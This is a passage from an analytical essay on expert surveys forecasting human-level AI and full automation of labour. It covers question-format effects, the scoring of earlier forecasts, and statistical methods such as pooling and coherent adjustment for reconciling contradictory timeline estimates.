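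These respondents were members of the public. AI researchers and experienced forecasters may be less easily influenced, because many of them have thought about the question before and are more used to small probabilities. But an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of 750, and AI Impacts asks about extinction only in percentages.

### The dispute over three scenarios

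Answers can also appear to conflict because a report describes the question wrongly. In 2025 FRI started a regular survey of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. FRI first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. The experts had actually estimated what percentage of panel members would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

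Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't, so the average share she should expect is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 28%. Because FRI scores forecasts by squared error, 28% is her best answer. If FRI scored the plain size of the error instead, her best answer would be 15%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Neither answer equals the 20% chance she gives rapid progress. Another forecaster could answer 28% while being certain that progress will be moderate, because he expects the panel to disagree and 28% of it to choose "rapid".

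FRI used the complicated wording so that forecasts could be scored by counting the panel's votes, even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. After critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, explained the problem, FRI corrected its report in December 2025. A comment on FRI's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, quotes the new wording, in which the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't fix answers from experts who misread the question, as at least one said he had.

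Critics also objected that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress. AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The experts could not choose a slower scenario. A co-author of the report replied that "best matching" covers slower progress too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. If people disagree about whether a scenario has already happened, they can give the same answer about 2030 while expecting very different things.

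In a later survey, FRI asked for a probability directly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2050, which implies only about a 40% chance overall (0.8 × 0.5). On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065. Linear interpolation between those dates gives an overall 50% chance by about 2058.

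### Do researchers make up a forecast when asked?

The format effect is the basis of an argument that many AI researchers have no forecast for HLMI until AI Impacts asks for one:

1. Both formats are about the same event.
2. The two groups of researchers are alike.
3. Their answers differ by about two decades.
4. Someone with a settled forecast would give the same forecast in either format.

If all four are true, many researchers must have constructed their answers on the spot, using whatever the question gave them.

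The first premise holds here, although it is doubtful for HLMI and FAOL. The second holds because AI Impacts assigned formats at random. Grace and colleagues removed contradictory answers from 206 people, about 7% of respondents, before the analysis, but this could explain the difference only if nearly all of those people had the same format and similar opinions. The third premise is true of the raw medians as well as the fitted curves. The difference seems larger in years than in probabilities, since at 20 years the medians differ by 20 percentage points. Within the fixed-probabilities group, the middle 70% of answers for the 50% date ranged from 7 to 50 years, so researchers differ from each other more than the two formats do.

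The fourth premise is the weak one, because a belief can be real without being precise. A researcher might think that the chance of HLMI within 20 years is between 30% and 50% and have no view on where in that range it lies. Without changing her mind, she could answer 30% when asked for the chance within 20 years, and 20 years when asked when the chance will reach 50%. On this view, the format effect measures how vague the researchers' beliefs are.

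Changes in the dates over time support this. Between 2022 and 2023, the wait for HLMI fell from 37 to 24 years and the wait for FAOL from 142 to 93, a drop of 35% in both cases. From 2023 to 2024, they fell by 25% and 20% respectively. Different people answered the two questions, and their forecasts were far apart, yet both groups seem to have reacted to the same news by about the same proportion. The match may be partly luck, given how imprecise the FAOL dates are. But if people had been making up numbers, the two dates would have had little reason to move together.

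FRI asked its panel twice, nine months apart, how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast. This is weaker evidence of stable judgement than it seems, because if forecasts on the scale had a standard deviation of one level, two people picked at random would give forecasts within one level of each other about half the time. Both surveys also used the same question, and someone who makes up an answer may make up the same one again when given the same cues.

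*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test of expert judgement, a tournament run by FRI. Specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, particularly about AI, and neither group changed the other's forecasts much. Participants whose forecasts had no basis should have been easier to persuade, although people also defend a forecast once they have stated it to others.

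Together, these results suggest that researchers have fairly settled general views, such as "HLMI is likely this century but not soon", but little basis for saying whether that means 20 years or 40, so the question's format has a large influence on the number they give. Averages of these answers can still show whether researchers have become more optimistic, but their exact level depends partly on how AI Impacts asked the question.

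Another defence of the experts is that only their distant dates are unstable. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), a blog post from the think tank Rethink Priorities, provides some support for this. It compares the two formats for ten narrow tasks at a ten-year horizon. The fixed-years format gave later forecasts for five tasks, the same for three and earlier for two, whereas for distant HLMI the effect has been in the same direction in every round.

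Distance probably makes dates less stable, but it isn't the whole explanation. The question format can also have a large effect on near milestones, as it did for retail salespeople. For a song good enough for the US top forty, the median respondent in 2016 gave a 50% chance within ten years in one format and only 27.5% in the other. For FAOL, the most distant milestone, the two formats nearly agree on when the chance reaches 10%, with 40 years in one and 50 in the other.

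### Does incoherence predict inaccuracy?

When forecasts are incoherent, at least some of them must be inaccurate. In the fixed-years format in 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 35% chance within 20 years and FAOL 12%. If HLMI implies FAOL, then the FAOL figure is at least 22 percentage points too low if the HLMI figure is right, and the HLMI figure is at least 22 points too high if the FAOL figure is right. The conflict doesn't show which figure is wrong. Removing it would not guarantee a good forecast either, since someone who thinks that none of the milestones will ever be reached is also coherent.

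Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, write that recent evidence suggests more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate. No good separate test of coherence existed, so they developed a questionnaire that measures how well people understand and apply the rules of probability. In an earlier talk, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (2021), they said coherence was one of several predictors of accuracy, along with numerical reasoning and a tendency to revise beliefs in small steps, but that past accuracy was a better predictor than any of these.

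Nobody has a record of past accuracy in forecasting HLMI, so indirect measures matter more. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about forecasting in general, because scoring real forecasts can take months or years, while cognitive tests are quick and also predict performance. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an FRI paper led by Mark Himmelstein, presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy on a wide variety of questions. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87, which is very high for a psychological test, but it covers the whole test and doesn't show how much coherence contributes.

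A newsletter article about the test describes another way to evaluate forecasters, by asking them what other forecasters will predict. Researchers have found this almost as good as scoring them against real outcomes. This finding makes FRI's question about the panel's future votes look less strange, though the question was a poor way to find out what the experts themselves believed.

This research links the coherence of individuals to their accuracy, but the HLMI and FAOL dates conflict between groups, so it does not show that the conflict is evidence of bad forecasting by AI researchers. The survey does contain some individual incoherence, in the answers that Grace and colleagues removed because the probabilities fell over time. Even so, a researcher who gave such an answer may have misread the form and still know a great deal about AI. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, some people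 gave values that fell when they should have risen, or that rose and then fell like a bell curve, which suggested to the experimenters that these people were confused about what the boxes were for.

### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

The most direct evidence on the respondents' judgement is whether their earlier forecasts came true. The Rethink Priorities post checked 32 narrow tasks from the 2016 survey in February 2023. It used the median answers from the fixed-probabilities format and worked as follows:

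1. To match AI Impacts' definition of a feasible task, the author looked at what respondents expected within five and a half years and allowed one more year for a laboratory to do it.
2. He judged from public information whether AI had done each task.
3. He gave each task the highest of the three probabilities (10%, 50% or 90%) whose year had passed, or 10% if none had.
4. He calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for a task that AI had done and 0 for one it hadn't.

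The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gets 0.25. The author estimated that they had expected about 9 of the tasks to be done by then, and he judged that 10 were. He concluded that they had done "a fairly good job".

The total is certainly close. The Brier score is less impressive when compared with some very simple forecasts, which can be scored from the table in the post:

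| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Researchers' medians | 0.21 |
| 31% for every task | 0.21 |
| 50% for every task | 0.25 |
| 10% for every task | 0.26 |
| Researchers' medians, shuffled among the tasks | 0.27 on average |

AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, so the best single probability to give every task was 31%. That would have scored as well as the researchers' forecasts, though nobody could have known the number in 2016. The researchers were somewhat better than chance at judging which tasks would come first. AI had done four of the eight tasks they gave at least a 50% chance, and six of the other 24. When the author shuffled the forecasts once, he got a score of 0.31, where lower is better. The average over all shuffles is lower than that, so the researchers' advantage over random guessing was smaller than in his comparison.

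Rounding probabilities down, which the author thought was unfair to the researchers, makes little difference to the score. Drawing straight lines between their three answers instead gives 0.22.

He also tested whether later or earlier dates would have done better. He reports a score of 0.26 when every forecast wait is multiplied by 1.5 and 0.29 when every wait is divided by 1.5. Applying his rounding rule to the published table gives 0.24 and 0.25 instead. The actual forecasts did best on both sets of figures, but the differences are small for a sample of 32 tasks.

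Readers of the post disputed some of its judgements, and changing even one can shift the researchers' score. In early 2023 one commenter thought that ChatGPT could already get high marks for a high-school history essay. The author had a history teacher mark an essay by ChatGPT, and she gave it 5 out of 9. If he had counted this task as done, the score would have been 0.24 instead of 0.21. He had already changed his mind about two other tasks, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. He also warned that laboratories may have achieved some of the tasks in secret.

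Early 2023 was also an awkward time for the test because, for 15 of the 32 tasks, the median respondent had put even odds at exactly ten years, in mid-2026. Scoring the forecasts again now would cover 28 tasks that respondents had given at least even odds of being achieved by now. It could also include the fixed-years format for the first time, because the earliest date in that format was ten years ahead. The accuracy of the formats could then be compared.

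### Later forecasts and outcomes up to 2026

Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI scored forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject specialists had made in 2022, on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so neither the superforecasters' record nor the specialists' knowledge gave an overall advantage. Equal accuracy doesn't rule out shared mistakes, and the result isn't specific to AI, because the tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

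A more recent case suggests that experts expected too little progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that AI can complete at least 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. In April and May 2026, FRI asked its panel how high this figure would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey began.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 |
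|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 3 hours |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast with more than seven months left. The experts' median will be too low if the record rises by about another 10% before the end of the year. This is only one forecast of one measure, and the record can jump whenever METR tests a new model. Still, most of the progress the experts expected over about eight months happened within three weeks.

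### What near milestones can show about distant ones

Accurate forecasts of near-term milestones show that researchers understand the current technology and its recent pace. But a date for HLMI or FAOL depends mostly on how long that pace will last and what obstacles remain at the end, and accurate short-term forecasts can't show whether researchers know either. The Rethink Priorities post reports no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well in the short term also do so in the long term.

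Researchers don't seem to derive their dates for distant milestones from their dates for nearer ones. AI Impacts asked about 18 tasks in both 2016 and 2023, and the forecast date moved later for 15 of them, while the date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. Part of the delay is automatic, because AI may already have done some of the tasks and respondents can't answer with a date in the past. But if researchers treated narrow tasks as steps towards HLMI, such widespread delays should have pushed the HLMI date later, or at least kept it from moving so much earlier.

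The near-term record can still help us judge how large an error would remove each conflict. Suppose researchers' estimates of waiting times can be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. A wait of 17 years could then be as long as 25, and one of 34 as short as 23, so errors of this size could reconcile the two formats for HLMI. They couldn't reconcile the two milestones, because the 24 years for HLMI could grow only to 36 and the 93 years for FAOL could shrink only to 62. To meet in the middle, at about 47 years, both forecasts would have to be wrong by a factor of two, in opposite directions.

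Narrow tasks are also a poor test of the FAOL forecast, because it depends on the hardest whole job rather than on separate abilities. Forecasts for easier whole jobs would be a better test, and the first of these can be checked soon. In 2016 the respondents' median forecasts were 2027 for truck drivers and 2031 for retail salespeople.

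## Combining contradictory answers into one forecast

The 2023 AI Impacts survey gives two dates for when AI will match people at everything, 2047 for machines that can do every task (HLMI) and 2116 for machines that can do every job (FAOL). Anyone who accepts that HLMI implies FAOL can't believe both forecasts. They can keep the forecasts separate despite the contradiction, treat all the answers as responses to one question, or change both forecasts just enough to make them consistent.

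### Reporting the two dates separately

Grace and colleagues put both dates in the abstract of their paper on the 2023 round and never combine them. Portfolio also reports two separate dates for the 2024 round, so AI Impacts seems to have kept this policy.

Reporting the dates separately has advantages. Each date comes from a question that people actually answered, and a badly worded question about jobs can't distort the date for tasks. Readers can also choose the date that suits their purpose. Someone who thinks the FAOL date is late because of obstacles other than machines' abilities may prefer the HLMI date as a measure of ability.

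Many readers see only one of the dates. Adamczewski checked the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of works citing the 2023 survey paper. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

Seven articles are a very small sample, and not a random one, since Google Scholar's ranking determines which articles come first. Even if Adamczewski had drawn them at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such articles that give only HLMI would run from about 42% to nearly 100%. But the lean towards HLMI is probably not a coincidence. If each of the six articles with a single date had been equally likely to give either date, all six would have given HLMI only one time in 64. One of the six is about AI and real interest rates, where a difference of 69 years could change the conclusion.

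AI Impacts has itself encouraged this habit. Grace (2022) announced that year's survey results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* She led with the 37-year wait for HLMI and admitted that the figure "biasedly" left out the answers about FAOL. Portfolio's article gives the HLMI date for all four rounds and the FAOL date only for the latest.

Separate dates also cause trouble for anyone who uses both. A government that bases its safety rules on 2047 and its pension plans on 2116 is relying on two forecasts that can't both be right.

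### Adamczewski's pooled forecast

Adamczewski prefers to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of the same question. He reanalysed the 2023 answers as follows:

1. He fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers. Instead of gamma curves, which usually miss some of the points, he used flexible curves that pass through all of them.
2. He put the HLMI and FAOL curves into one pool. Because more people had dated HLMI, he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. With 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL, each FAOL answer counts about 2.2 times.
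3. For each year, he took the median of all the probabilities in the pool, where Grace and colleagues had taken the mean.

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 79 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 792 |
| Both, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 55 |

The 50% date for FAOL in this table is six years earlier than the published 2116, although Adamczewski lists it under the original method.

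He advises against quoting only the 50% year. For a short summary, he suggests saying that researchers think automating all tasks or occupations is unlikely to be feasible by 2048 (20%) but probably will be by 2103 (80%).

The pooled forecast in the last column of the table runs from 20% to 80% in less time than the HLMI forecast, although it should be less certain because it combines two groups that disagree by decades. It also reaches 80% before either of the separate forecasts. The cause is the switch from the mean to the median. Pooling can't be the cause, because in any year the mean or median of a merged group lies between those of the two groups. The flexible curves aren't the cause either, since Adamczewski found that they hardly change the aggregate.

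Suppose three of ten respondents think machines will never do every job, and the other seven are certain that they will by 2100. The mean probability is then 70% for 2100 and every later year, while the median is 100%. The reverse happens at early dates, when a few optimists raise the mean but the median stays near zero. Adamczewski compared the mean and median for HLMI, FAOL and the four occupations, and in every case the median started below the mean and later overtook it.

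The dates in the table allow a rough estimate of the pooled forecast using the mean. Since the two questions have equal weight, the pooled curve would run halfway between the HLMI and FAOL curves. It would reach 20% around 2037, about 11 years earlier than in Adamczewski's forecast, and 50% by about 2080. In 2110, when HLMI is at 80% and FAOL at 50%, it would be at only 65%. The choice between mean and median therefore has little effect on the 50% year but a large effect on the years for lower and higher probabilities.

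The combined forecast also depends on how the answers are weighted. If every respondent counted once, HLMI answers would make up 69% of the pool. Using the mean and linear interpolation between the dates in the table, the 50% year would be about 12 years earlier than if each question had equal weight.

Adamczewski reports high confidence that flexible curves are an improvement, moderate confidence in pooling HLMI with FAOL, and very low confidence in using the median. He chose the median mainly for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability.

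Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which some forecasters recommend because it gives more weight to extreme answers. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1%. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero. In the fixed-years format, the median probability of FAOL within ten years was exactly 0%, so the method can't work here unless the analyst first replaces the extreme answers with milder ones. He tried this and found that the result depends heavily on where the cut-off is.

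He is most confident in the change that shows how much respondents disagree. In his pool, the middle half of the probabilities runs from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Those ranges correct the false impression of certainty given by the narrow pooled curve.

### For and against treating the questions as one

Adamczewski's main argument for a combined forecast is that people will remember one number from a survey, whatever its authors do. If the authors don't combine the two answers, readers will take whichever one fits what they already think.

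He also points out that Grace and colleagues already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also conflict. If answers that depend on wording should never be merged, there should be four headline dates instead of two.

This second argument is weaker than it looks. An average of the two formats is still a forecast of HLMI, because both asked about HLMI with the same definition. But tasks and jobs may be different things to the people who answered. If the HLMI group had bounded mental tasks in mind and the FAOL group had whole jobs in mind, then 2073 is not a forecast for either. If machines mastered every bounded task in 2050 and every job in 2100, it would be impossible to say whether the pooled forecast had been too early or too late.

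Equal weights are also hard to justify, because they depend on how many questions AI Impacts chose to ask about human-level AI. It asked two, so FAOL gets half the weight. If it had added a question about machines replacing every employee of a large company, FAOL's share would have dropped to a third, even if nobody had changed their mind. Counting each respondent once is no better, since AI Impacts also decided how many people got each question. Resampling adds no information, because the pool still contains only 774 people's opinions about FAOL. A margin of error that treated the copies as new respondents would therefore be too small.

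Finally, pooling doesn't change the date for AI researcher, which in 2023 was between 2050 and 2116. If that date was later than the pooled forecast of 2073, machines are still predicted to do every job before they can do this one. An earlier date would put the two in the right order, but only by chance, because the method doesn't enforce it.

### De Finetti's result on incoherent forecasts

A third approach changes the forecasts as little as possible to satisfy the ordering constraint. Its justification comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who showed that incoherent probabilities lead to a loss whatever happens.

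He expressed the cost in two ways, and the simpler one uses bets. In the fixed-years format in 2023, the average probability of arrival within 20 years (by 2043) was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. Suppose someone is willing to trade at both prices. They pay 34.7 cents for a ticket worth $1 if HLMI arrives by 2043, and for 12.3 cents they sell a ticket that obliges them to pay $1 if FAOL arrives by then, which leaves them 22.4 cents down. If both milestones arrive by 2043, they receive a dollar and pay a dollar, and if neither does, no more money changes hands, so they lose 22.4 cents in either case. If only FAOL arrives by then, they lose a dollar more.

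The other version is about accuracy, measured by adding up the squared errors that the Brier score averages. De Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a smaller total in every possible outcome. For a coherent set, no such alternative exists.

Each forecast is a point on a graph with the probability of HLMI on the horizontal axis and the probability of FAOL on the vertical axis. If HLMI implies FAOL, only three outcomes are possible: neither arrives (0, 0), only FAOL arrives (0, 1), or both arrive (1, 1). Coherent forecasts are weighted averages of these three points, so they fill the triangle between them. The survey's forecast, (0.347, 0.123), lies outside the triangle, below its diagonal edge.

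The next step is to move the forecast to the nearest point of the triangle, which mathematicians call projecting it. The shortest path meets the diagonal at a right angle, and the whole triangle lies on the far side of the diagonal, so every corner is closer to the new point than to the old one. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner that represents the actual outcome, so projection reduces the squared error whichever outcome occurs.

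### The 2023 answers after adjustment

For 2043, the task is to find probabilities h for HLMI and f for FAOL that minimize

(h − 0.347)² + (f − 0.123)², subject to f ≥ h.

In the solution, h and f both equal the average of the two numbers, 0.235. HLMI drops by 11.2 percentage points and FAOL rises by the same amount.

| Outcome by 2043 | Squared error before | Squared error after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
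| Neither arrives | 0.136 | 0.110 | −0.025 |
| Only FAOL arrives | 0.890 | 0.640 | −0.249 |
| Both arrive | 1.196 | 1.170 | −0.025 |
| Only HLMI arrives (ruled out) | 0.442 | 0.640 | +0.199 |

The error falls in all three permitted outcomes, but the guaranteed improvement is modest. It is 18% of the original error if neither milestone arrives and 2% if both do.

The last row shows how much depends on the claim that HLMI implies FAOL. The adjustment makes the forecast worse if machines can do every task but still not every job, so anyone who thinks that outcome possible has to allow for it. The adjustment improves the forecast on average only if "HLMI without FAOL" is at most 11.2 percentage points more probable than "FAOL without HLMI". For a reader who takes "task" in the narrow sense, the difference could easily be larger.

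The same calculation works for the other dates in the survey:

| Comparison | HLMI | FAOL | Both after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 18.3% | 6.0% | 12% |
| Within 20 years | 34.7% | 12.3% | 23.5% |
| HLMI within 40 years, FAOL within 50 | 54.6% | 24.7% | 40% |

HLMI has the higher probability every time, so coherent adjustment moves both milestones to their average, which is also the result of pooling with an equally weighted mean. If HLMI had the lower probability, adjustment would leave the answers unchanged, but pooling would still average them.

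The adjusted forecast also has the two milestones arriving together, because the adjustment makes the smallest possible change and stops as soon as the curves touch. The constraint also allows FAOL to come many years before HLMI, and the adjustment gives no evidence about which is more likely.

### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are only one option. The blog post *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), a follow-up to Richard Pettigrew's work on this subject, traces the general method to a 2006 paper by Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi, who called it the coherent approximation principle. The method is based on minimal mutilation, the post's term for changing the experts' probabilities no more than coherence requires.

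One can apply this to every individual answer instead of to the two averages. The best forecast is then the coherent one with the smallest total squared distance to everything respondents said. Since 1,714 people dated HLMI and 774 dated FAOL, moving the HLMI figure by a point costs more than moving the FAOL figure by a point. The result for 2043 is

(1,714 × 0.347 + 774 × 0.123) / 2,488 ≈ 0.277.

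(The averages come from the fixed-years half of the sample, where the ratio between the groups is about the same.)

With these weights, de Finetti's guarantee applies only to the weighted error, so the plain sum of squared errors can increase. If neither milestone arrives by 2043, for example, that sum rises from 0.136 to 0.154.

The gap between the averages is far too large to be chance, so the greater precision of the larger group's average doesn't justify weighting by the number of respondents. Having more respondents also doesn't make a question better. Using only the HLMI answers gives 34.7% for both milestones, and using only the FAOL answers gives 12.3%. The method allows any weights in between, so it replaces the survey's disagreement about 2043 with a disagreement about weights.

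### Adding the AI researcher

Automation of the AI researcher job adds a third milestone to the ordering, because it must be at least as probable as FAOL at every date. The calculation is still easy. It lists the milestones in their required order, merges any neighbours whose probabilities are out of order by giving both their average, and repeats the merging until all the probabilities are in order.

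The tables of raw answers in Adamczewski's report cover HLMI and FAOL but not AI researcher. It turns out that the missing number matters little. Call the average probability of automating AI researchers by 2043 x. Provided that the group that dated both AI researcher and FAOL kept them in order on average, x is at least 12.3%. There are two cases:

- If x is 23.5% or more, it is already in order after HLMI and FAOL have merged at 23.5%, so it stays as it is.
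- If x is lower, all three merge at (34.7% + 12.3% + x) / 3, which is between 19.8% and 23.5%.

The combined probabilities for HLMI and FAOL are between 19.8% and 23.5% whatever the respondents said about AI researchers. The third milestone can only lower them, because it gives the people who answered about jobs a second vote. Adding more jobs that respondents expect to be automated late would lower them further, although answers about each new job are weaker evidence about HLMI than answers to a direct question.

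In the 2016 survey, the median probabilities within 20 years were 10% for HLMI, 1% for AI researcher and 0.01% for FAOL. Combining them with equal weights gives 3.7% for all three. This moderately lowers the HLMI forecast but raises the FAOL forecast from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 27, which few of the people who gave the original answer would accept as a minimal change.

### Other ways to measure the smallest change

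Squared distance treats a move from 0.01% to 3.7% as smaller than a move from 10% to 3.7%. There are alternatives. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, compares it with generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory. For an original probability c and a new probability x, this adds up

x · log(x/c) − x + c

over all the events. It is sensitive to ratios, so multiplying a tiny probability by several hundred counts as a big change.

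With this measure, the 2016 figures for HLMI and FAOL merge at about 0.3%, and AI researcher stays at 1%. That is less than a tenth of the 3.7% that squared distance gives. For the larger probabilities of 2023 the choice matters much less, and HLMI and FAOL merge at 20.7% instead of 23.5%. (The measure isn't symmetric. If the original and new probabilities swap places in the formula, the answer is the ordinary average again.)

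Pettigrew mainly asks whether to correct each expert's probabilities first and then average them, or to average first and correct the result. In his example, two flu experts judge whether the next pandemic will come in 2019. Amira gives 50% to yes and 10% to no, and Benito gives 20% and 60%. Neither pair adds up to 100%. Correcting by squared distance adds the same amount to both of an expert's numbers, which gives Amira 70% and 30%, and Benito 30% and 70%. Correcting by the Kullback-Leibler measure multiplies both of an expert's numbers by the same factor, which gives Amira 83% and 17%, and Benito 25% and 75%.

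Suppose Amira's opinion has a weight of 40% and Benito's 60%. With squared distance, the final probability of a pandemic in 2019 is 46% whether we correct the experts' opinions before or after averaging them. With the Kullback-Leibler correction, it is 48% if we correct first and 44% if we average first. Pettigrew proves that, within a broad family of distance measures, squared distance is the only one for which the order never matters when the experts' opinions are averaged, which is a good reason to pair it with the mean.

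His main results are about lists of exclusive possibilities, such as "pandemic in 2019" and "no pandemic in 2019". For an ordering constraint, the sequence of steps can matter even with squared distance. Take two invented researchers:

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 60% | 20% |
| Researcher B | 10% | 50% |
| Average of the original answers | 35% | 35% |
| Average after correcting A to 40% and 40% | 25% | 45% |

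A's answers are contradictory because they put FAOL after HLMI, while B's put it before. Averaging the original answers cancels out these gaps, so the average needs no correction. Correcting A's answers before averaging gives a different forecast, with FAOL well before HLMI, because it preserves B's opinion that machines will take over all jobs before they can do every task.

AI Impacts' data don't allow analysts to correct only the respondents who contradict themselves, because nobody dated both HLMI and FAOL. If the same people answered both questions, analysts could identify those who contradict themselves, correct only those people's forecasts, and keep the lags that the others believe in.

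### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

Correcting each person's answers separately also shows how much correction each person needs, and several researchers have used this to weight forecasters. Suppose one person gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 30% chance of not happening, while another says 90% and 60%. The first person's answers need no correction, but the second person's must each be lowered by 25 points to make them total 100%. A method that weights by coherence would rely more on the first person.

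Simple averages also have trouble with forecasters who skip questions. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) points out that linear averaging needs experts who are coherent and who answer every question. The AI Impacts survey doesn't meet the second requirement because, by design, no respondent answered both the HLMI and FAOL questions. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) gives more credible forecasters extra weight when finding the nearest coherent forecast. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) uses several related judgements from each person to improve the group's forecast of a single event.

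Combining forecasts also becomes harder to compute as the number of events grows. The chain of three milestones has only four possible outcomes, but 30 events with no simple structure can have more than a billion. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues address this problem in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. For HLMI and FAOL, the calculation fits on one line.

Giving more weight to coherent forecasters made real group forecasts of sports and economic events more accurate, and later studies extended the approach to US presidential elections. These gains go beyond de Finetti's guarantee, which covers the correction but not the weights, since coherent forecasters do not necessarily know more about the subject.

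It is less clear that the gains would carry over to HLMI. Careless forecasters do worse on sports results and elections partly because careful ones can look up base rates in long records, but there are no base rates for HLMI. A researcher could also score perfectly on coherence by giving every milestone the same probability without any thought.

Still, the survey data could be used to test whether giving more weight to people with consistent answers shrinks the gap between HLMI and FAOL. People in the FAOL group also dated five individual jobs, so each of them had five chances to put a job after the automation of all jobs. People in the HLMI group dated up to four narrow tasks, most of which machines should be able to do by the time they can do every task. An analyst would need to score each person on the share of comparisons they got wrong rather than the number, since the two groups had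 different numbers of chances to make a mistake.

If the gap between the two groups shrank a lot, carelessness would explain more of it than random assignment suggests. If it stayed the same, weighting by coherence would not help resolve this conflict, since careful people in each group could have understood their own question well but differently from how the other group understood theirs.

### When one of the questions was misread

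Coherent adjustment spreads the correction across both forecasts, even when only one is wrong. Suppose the FAOL answers are right, the true probability of each milestone by 2043 is 12.3%, and the HLMI group gave 34.7% because it interpreted "task" too narrowly. Adjusting with equal weights reduces the HLMI forecast's error from 22.4 to 11.2 percentage points, but makes the FAOL forecast 11.2 points too high. The avoidable part of the expected squared error falls from 0.050 to 0.025 in total, as de Finetti's result implies. However, a labour ministry that needed only the FAOL forecast would have been better off without the adjustment.

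The adjustment does more harm if both groups were right about the events they had in mind. In that case, 34.7% is a good forecast for bounded tasks and 12.3% is a good forecast for whole jobs, and the adjustment replaces both with bad ones. Pettigrew excludes such cases by assuming that the experts' beliefs are actually incoherent, and don't just appear so because they were measured badly. Whether that assumption holds for the AI Impacts survey is disputed.

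An analyst who wants a single number therefore has to choose weights that reflect a view of what went wrong. Someone who thinks the list of hard jobs made the FAOL group too pessimistic might give the HLMI answers three times as much weight, which gives 29% for 2043. Someone who thinks the list corrected a real oversight would reverse the weights and get 18%. An analyst who thinks the two groups were dating different events should keep the forecasts separate and say which event each one refers to.

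## Forecasting milestones as a sequence

Coherent adjustment repairs contradictory forecasts after people have made them. Forecasters can avoid the contradiction from the start by dating only the first milestone and then estimating the lag until the next one. The second date then can't come before the first. Estimating the lag also makes forecasters think about what happens between the milestones, which AI Impacts never asked anyone to do for HLMI and FAOL.

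### A first date and a lag

Let X be the first milestone, Y the later one and L the lag between them in years. The probability that Y has arrived by year t is

P(Y by t) = Σ P(X in year x) · P(L ≤ t − x, given X in year x),

where the sum runs over every year x up to t. For each year in which X might arrive, the forecaster multiplies the probability of that year by the probability that the lag is short enough for Y to follow by t.

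Years after t add nothing to the total, because the lag can't be negative. For years up to t, the second factor is never more than 1, so the total can't exceed the sum of the first factors, which is the probability of X by t. Y is therefore never more probable than X by any date, as the ordering constraint requires.

Suppose a forecaster thinks machines will be able to do AI research from 2030, 2040 or 2060, with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. She expects them to need another 2, 10 or 30 years before they can do every task, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. That gives nine possible futures:

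| AI research | Every task 2 years later | 10 years later | 30 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2032 (9%) | 2040 (12%) | 2060 (9%) |
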